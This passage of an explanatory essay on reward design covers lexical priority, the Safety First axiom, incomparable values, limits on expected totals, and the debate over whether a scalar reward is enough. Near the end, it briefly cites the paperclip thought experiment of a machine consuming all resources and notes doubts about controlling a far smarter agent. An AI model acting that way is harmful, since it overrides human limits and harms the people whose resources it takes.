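But it fails for lotteries. A 50% chance of an hour of philosophy, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5, while nine hours of coffee for certain have a value of 0.9. Someone who gives philosophy strict priority still prefers the lottery, because only the lottery offers any chance of philosophy.

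### Why a large weight is no substitute

Some utilitarians hold that no amount of mild pleasure can make up for extreme agony. A designer might try to represent this view with a heavy penalty, such as a reward of −1,000 for an episode of agony. When outcomes are certain, the agent refuses agony in exchange for less than 1,000 units of pleasure. But a 5% chance of agony lowers the expected reward by only 50, so the agent accepts that risk for 100 units of mild pleasure.

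If the penalty is raised to 1,000,000, the same problem remains at smaller probabilities. The 5% chance now lowers expected value by 50,000, but a chance of 1 in 20,000 still lowers it by only 50. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because options with a 1% and a 50% risk of agony would both have an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent would be indifferent between them.

A large penalty for agony can work if the designer knows the environment. Suppose no option yields more than 1,000 units of pleasure, and any two options with different risks of agony differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a penalty above 1,000/0.001 = 1,000,000, the option with the lower risk always ranks higher. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar may be enough for a specific task of this kind, but they study goals that have to hold in any environment.

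### Lists of numbers instead of one

In the volume that contained Debreu's paper, Melvin Hausner extended expected utility to rankings of lotteries that are complete, transitive and independent but need not be continuous. We can represent such a ranking by giving each outcome a list of numbers, averaging each entry separately and comparing the averages lexically. If the ranking is also continuous, a list with one entry is enough.

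Hausner's theorem doesn't tell us how many entries a particular view needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition under which the answer is two. They add a single outcome, written o†, which is infinitely bad. Their Safety First axiom says that any lottery with some chance of o†, however small, is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. They also assume that:

- the ranking of all lotteries is complete, transitive and independent;
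- continuity holds among the safe lotteries, meaning those with no chance of o†;
- at least two safe outcomes differ in value.

According to their theorem, a ranking meets these conditions if and only if we can assign o† the pair (−1, 0) and each safe outcome a pair (0, u) so that comparing lotteries' average pairs lexically gives the same ranking. The first average is minus the probability of o†, so the lottery with the lower probability of o† ranks higher. The expected utility of the safe outcomes breaks ties.

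Safety First compares risky lotteries only with safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one option has a 3% risk of agony and another has a 5% risk. Both give agony with probability at least 3%, so we can set that shared part aside. In the remaining 97%, the first option is safe and the second has a 2 in 97 chance of agony, so the first is better, and by independence it is still better when we put the shared 3% back.

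For histories, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, in a form that also allows some events to end the task. If a step with reward r and multiplier γ comes before a future whose pair is (a, b), the new pair is

(a, (1 + a)r + γb)

The whole history has the same risk of agony as the future, and 1 + a is the probability of avoiding it. Suppose an hour worth 4 units is followed by a future with a 5% risk of agony and 20 units if all goes well. The future's pair is (−0.05, 19), since 0.95 × 20 = 19. With γ = 1, the whole history's pair is (−0.05, 22.8), since 0.95 × (4 + 20) = 22.8.

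This is a poor model of the utilitarian view about suffering. Every history that contains o† gets the same pair, (−1, 0), whatever else happens in it. A minute of agony then counts the same as a year of it, and once agony has begun the agent has no reason to end it. The model is better suited to a failure that a designer wants to prevent above all else than to a harm that varies in amount.

Their more general theorem does better by giving each step a list of rewards and a table of multipliers, in which higher-priority entries can affect lower-priority ones but never the reverse. We could give an hour of agony the reward (−1, 0) and an hour of mild pleasure the reward (0, 1), and add the lists. The agent would minimise expected hours of agony and use pleasure to break ties.

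Shakerinava and colleagues state the general theorem, like Hausner's, for lists of finite length. A finite list isn't always enough when histories can have any length. If each further hour of some activity made a history infinitely better, the list would need a separate entry for every number of hours.

Dropping continuity does little harm to planning. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, some fixed policy with one action for each state is best from every starting point, just as with an ordinary reward. The proof assumes that every entry has a multiplier below 1. The risk of agony in the Safety First model has a multiplier of exactly 1, so the proof doesn't directly cover that model. An agent can still plan backwards from the last step if the task has a limited length.

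The larger problem with lexical priority is ethical. Almost anything we do changes the probability of agony for someone, if only by one in a billion. Under lexical priority that difference decides the choice, however much pleasure is at stake, so the second entry would hardly ever matter. Lexical priority is as extreme about tiny risks of agony as maximizing expected total pleasure was about tiny chances of vast pleasures.

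### A sequence of slightly milder pains

Another objection to lexical priority doesn't involve risk. Suppose a person suffers one day of agony at intensity 100. Compare it with two days of pain at intensity 90, then four days at 81, and so on. Each pain is 10% milder than the one before but lasts twice as long, and seems worse overall. After 44 steps, the pain is a slight ache with an intensity of about 1 that lasts 48 billion years. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the day of agony.

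Some utilitarians accept this conclusion. They say we find it hard to believe only because we can't imagine 48 billion years. Their view is Archimedean, meaning that enough mild pain can outweigh any agony. A plain sum of rewards represents this view.

Someone who gives agony strict priority has to reject one of the steps and hold that some pain is worse than any duration of a pain 10% milder. The threshold might be the point at which a person can no longer bear the pain or think about anything else. But wherever it is, a small difference in intensity makes an enormous difference to what we should do. If the threshold is 50, it would be better to endure a million years at 49.9 than to take a one in a billion chance of a minute at 50.

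We can avoid the conclusion without strict priority if each further day of pain adds less badness than the one before. Suppose n days at intensity i have a badness of i × n/(n + 1). One day at 100 then has a badness of 50, and two days at 90 have a badness of 60, so the sequence starts as before. But no pain with an intensity below 50 can be as bad as the day of agony, however long it lasts. We can represent this view by assigning one number to each whole history. Its drawback, which it shares with the upper limit on utility, is that a later day of pain adds less badness than an earlier one that feels exactly the same.

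The philosopher Stuart Rachels instead argued in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998) that we should accept every step and still deny that the ache is worse than the agony. Larry Temkin, also a philosopher, developed a similar position, most fully in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He argues that the factors that matter can change with the comparison. On his view, we weigh intensity against duration when two pains are similar in intensity, but the length of a slight ache no longer counts when we compare it with agony.

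If they are right, single numbers can't represent the ranking, because the badness would have to increase at each of the 44 steps and still end up lower than it started. Lists of numbers compared lexically can't represent it either, because lexical comparison is also transitive.

A person who acted on such a ranking could go in circles. Starting with the ache, they would keep swapping their pain for the one before it in the sequence, which ranks as better, until they reached the day of agony. They would then swap the agony for the ache, which also ranks as better, and they might pay a small fee for every swap. Temkin and Rachels can reply that this is a reason to look ahead before swapping, and doesn't show that any of the comparisons is false. But an agent that looks ahead still needs some way to choose among the 45 pains, each of which is worse than another.

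### Values that cannot be compared

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Earlier, Ben was choosing between two exhibitions, and the weight he gave to the pain of impiety had no exact value, only a range from −0.1 to −0.5. The Adams exhibition was worth 9 to him and the Mapplethorpe exhibition was worth anything from 6.8 to 10, so neither was better for him.

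The two exhibitions aren't equally good either, as a small improvement shows. Suppose the Adams exhibition offers free coffee, which raises it to 9.5. It is now better than it was, so if it had been exactly as good as the Mapplethorpe exhibition before, it would now be better than that too. But 9.5 still lies between 6.8 and 10, so neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who has used arguments of this form, proposes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

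No single number can represent this. The two versions of the Adams exhibition must have different numbers, so whatever number we give the Mapplethorpe exhibition, at least one version will rank above or below it.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues give incomparability as one reason to be careful with the reward hypothesis. They suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach may share no measure with eating breakfast. They quote Chang's remark that "a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball" except in some respect, such as mass or length. They conclude that anyone who writes down a reward must reject both incomparability and incommensurability, the lack of a common measure.

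They attribute both restrictions to completeness, but completeness excludes only incomparability. A lexical ranking of philosophy and coffee is complete, although no amount of one is worth any amount of the other. The common measure comes from adding continuity. A hedonist can also answer the beach example, since the walk and the breakfast can be compared by how pleasant they are. Ben's case is harder to answer because the pleasantness itself is imprecise.

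The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that if we drop completeness and keep the other axioms in a suitable form, some utility u still gives the better of two lotteries a higher expected value whenever one is better. But a lottery may have a higher expected value without being better. For Ben, we could set the weight for impiety at −0.2. The Mapplethorpe exhibition is then worth 9.2, below the Adams exhibition with coffee and above the one without. These values never contradict a ranking that Ben accepts, but they add rankings that he doesn't accept.

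We need a set of utilities, one for each weight he might have, to represent exactly the rankings he accepts. One lottery is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every utility in the set. Nobody can maximise such a set directly, since different options may maximise different utilities.

The added rankings are useful in practice because they can prevent a series of swaps that leaves someone worse off. Suppose Ben has a ticket for the Adams exhibition with coffee. He may swap it for a Mapplethorpe ticket, since neither is better, and then swap that for an Adams ticket without coffee. His values permitted both swaps, but he has lost the coffee. An agent with the weight −0.2 would refuse the first swap. A scalar can therefore sensibly guide the choices of someone with incomparable values, even though it doesn't represent those values.

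### Limits on expected totals

Some goals, like the minimum standard for Paul's pleasure, maximise one total while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues examine this kind of goal with an agent that chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. Each history has a main total and a second total:

| History | Main total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
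| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the expected main total while keeping the expected second total at or above 0. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected totals of 0.5 and 0, so it meets the limit. B has totals of 1 and −1, so it violates the limit, and A is therefore better.

Now suppose a coin toss gives A or B on heads and RR on tails. The expected totals are 0.25 and 0.5 with A, and 0.5 and 0 with B. Both options meet the limit, so B is now better, which violates independence. The agent would also abandon its plan to take B on heads. Once the coin lands heads, it prefers A, because the tails result no longer makes up for B's second total.

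Limits also violate continuity, although Bowling and colleagues' example of this mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit. Using LL as the outcome that breaks the limit corrects the example. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, with expected totals of 0 and 0. D is worse than A and better than LL. Any mixture of A and LL with some chance of LL breaks the limit and is worse than D, while A by itself is better than D, so no mixture is exactly as good as D.

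A limit on the risk of agony behaves differently from lexical priority, which satisfies independence. Suppose an agent may accept at most a 5% risk of agony and can choose between 100 units of pleasure with a 10% risk and 10 units with no risk. Under lexical priority, the agent chooses the safe option. Under the limit, the best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two, which gives an expected 55 units and exactly the 5% risk allowed.

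No Markov reward can make that coin toss the only best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that the best policies under a Markov reward are exactly those that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. If tossing the coin is best, both actions are on the list, so always taking the risky option is best too. In the example, a penalty of 900 for agony makes both options worth 10, and an agent that maximises this reward might take the 10% risk every time.

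The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. An unavoidable 3% risk early in a task leaves room for only about 2% later, so the agent has to treat a later choice differently than it would without that early risk. With lexical priority, as with an ordinary reward, risks the agent can no longer affect don't change its best choice.

### Whether a scalar reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise a scalar reward. They wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They preferred a general method for maximising a scalar reward to special methods for handling several objectives.

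In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a weighted combination can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose Peter and Paul can get (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). If Peter's weight is w and Paul's is 1 − w, the outcomes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4).

This objection applies to weighted sums but not to scalars in general. The sum of square roots, which gave priority to the worse off, is also a single number, and it ranks (4, 4) first. A utilitarian wouldn't choose (4, 4) anyway, because it has the lowest total. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger objection when they point out that no scalar can represent a lexical order, but this matters only to someone who accepts lexical priority.

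Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is also weaker than they suggest. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and the brain assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry. They infer that no single objective can describe such an animal. But a scalar reward that depends on the state can account for this, as in the example where each further glass of water earned less reward than the last.

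Their argument about flexibility applies even to a strict hedonist. If an agent stores only each hour's balance of pleasure over pain, and its designers later revise the exchange rate between the two, nobody can calculate the new balance from the old one. An agent that had stored the two amounts separately could adjust immediately. This is a good reason to learn from lists of rewards, though the agent still reduces each list to one number when it chooses.

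Vamplew and colleagues worry most about safety. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and develops wide-ranging abilities as a result. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment about a machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend giving an agent several objectives, with trade-offs that people can inspect and revise. That should make mistakes easier to find, but a list of objectives can omit something important just as a single number can. They also acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee control over an agent much more intelligent than people.

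*The Reward Hypothesis is False* presents tasks with several objectives, aversion to risk or conditions on what is possible as counterexamples to the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues instead ask which axiom each such task violates. The two sides' proofs are compatible, but the researchers disagree about whether the hypothesis was meant to cover goals that break the axioms.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar Markov reward, or a list of them, to make a set of acceptable policies more desirable than the rest. Every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies (those that never choose at random) has a list that works. Bowling and colleagues add that anything expressible by a list but not by a scalar violates at least one of their axioms.

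A list of rewards can help with an earlier task, in which a person could walk or read in the morning and again in the evening, and only the two policies that alternated were acceptable. No scalar Markov reward could separate those policies from walking twice and reading twice. With one reward for walking and another for reading, we can make each activity add 1 to its own total at either time of day. Since mornings had a total weight of 4/3 and evenings 2/3, each activity's reward is 3/4 in the morning and 3/2 in the evening.

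| Policy | Walking total | Reading total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, then read | 1 | 1 |
| Read, then walk | 1 | 1 |
| Walk both times | 2 | 0 |
| Read both times | 0 | 2 |

Requiring both totals to be at least 1 selects exactly the two policies that alternate.

Rewards made of several numbers can't distinguish between policies that lead to the same histories. Someone who stays at home but would rescue a swimmer if they were at the lake gets the same rewards as someone who stays at home and wouldn't, however many numbers each reward contains.

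A policy that uses chance can meet the requirement without alternating. Suppose a person tosses a coin once, then always walks if it lands heads and always reads if it lands tails. The expected totals are 1 and 1. Another person uses the coin to choose between the two alternating policies and also gets 1 and 1. On average, each of them walks on half of all mornings and half of all evenings, so rewards that depend only on the activity and the time of day give both people the same expected totals. The rewards can differ between the two people only if the state also records the morning's activity.
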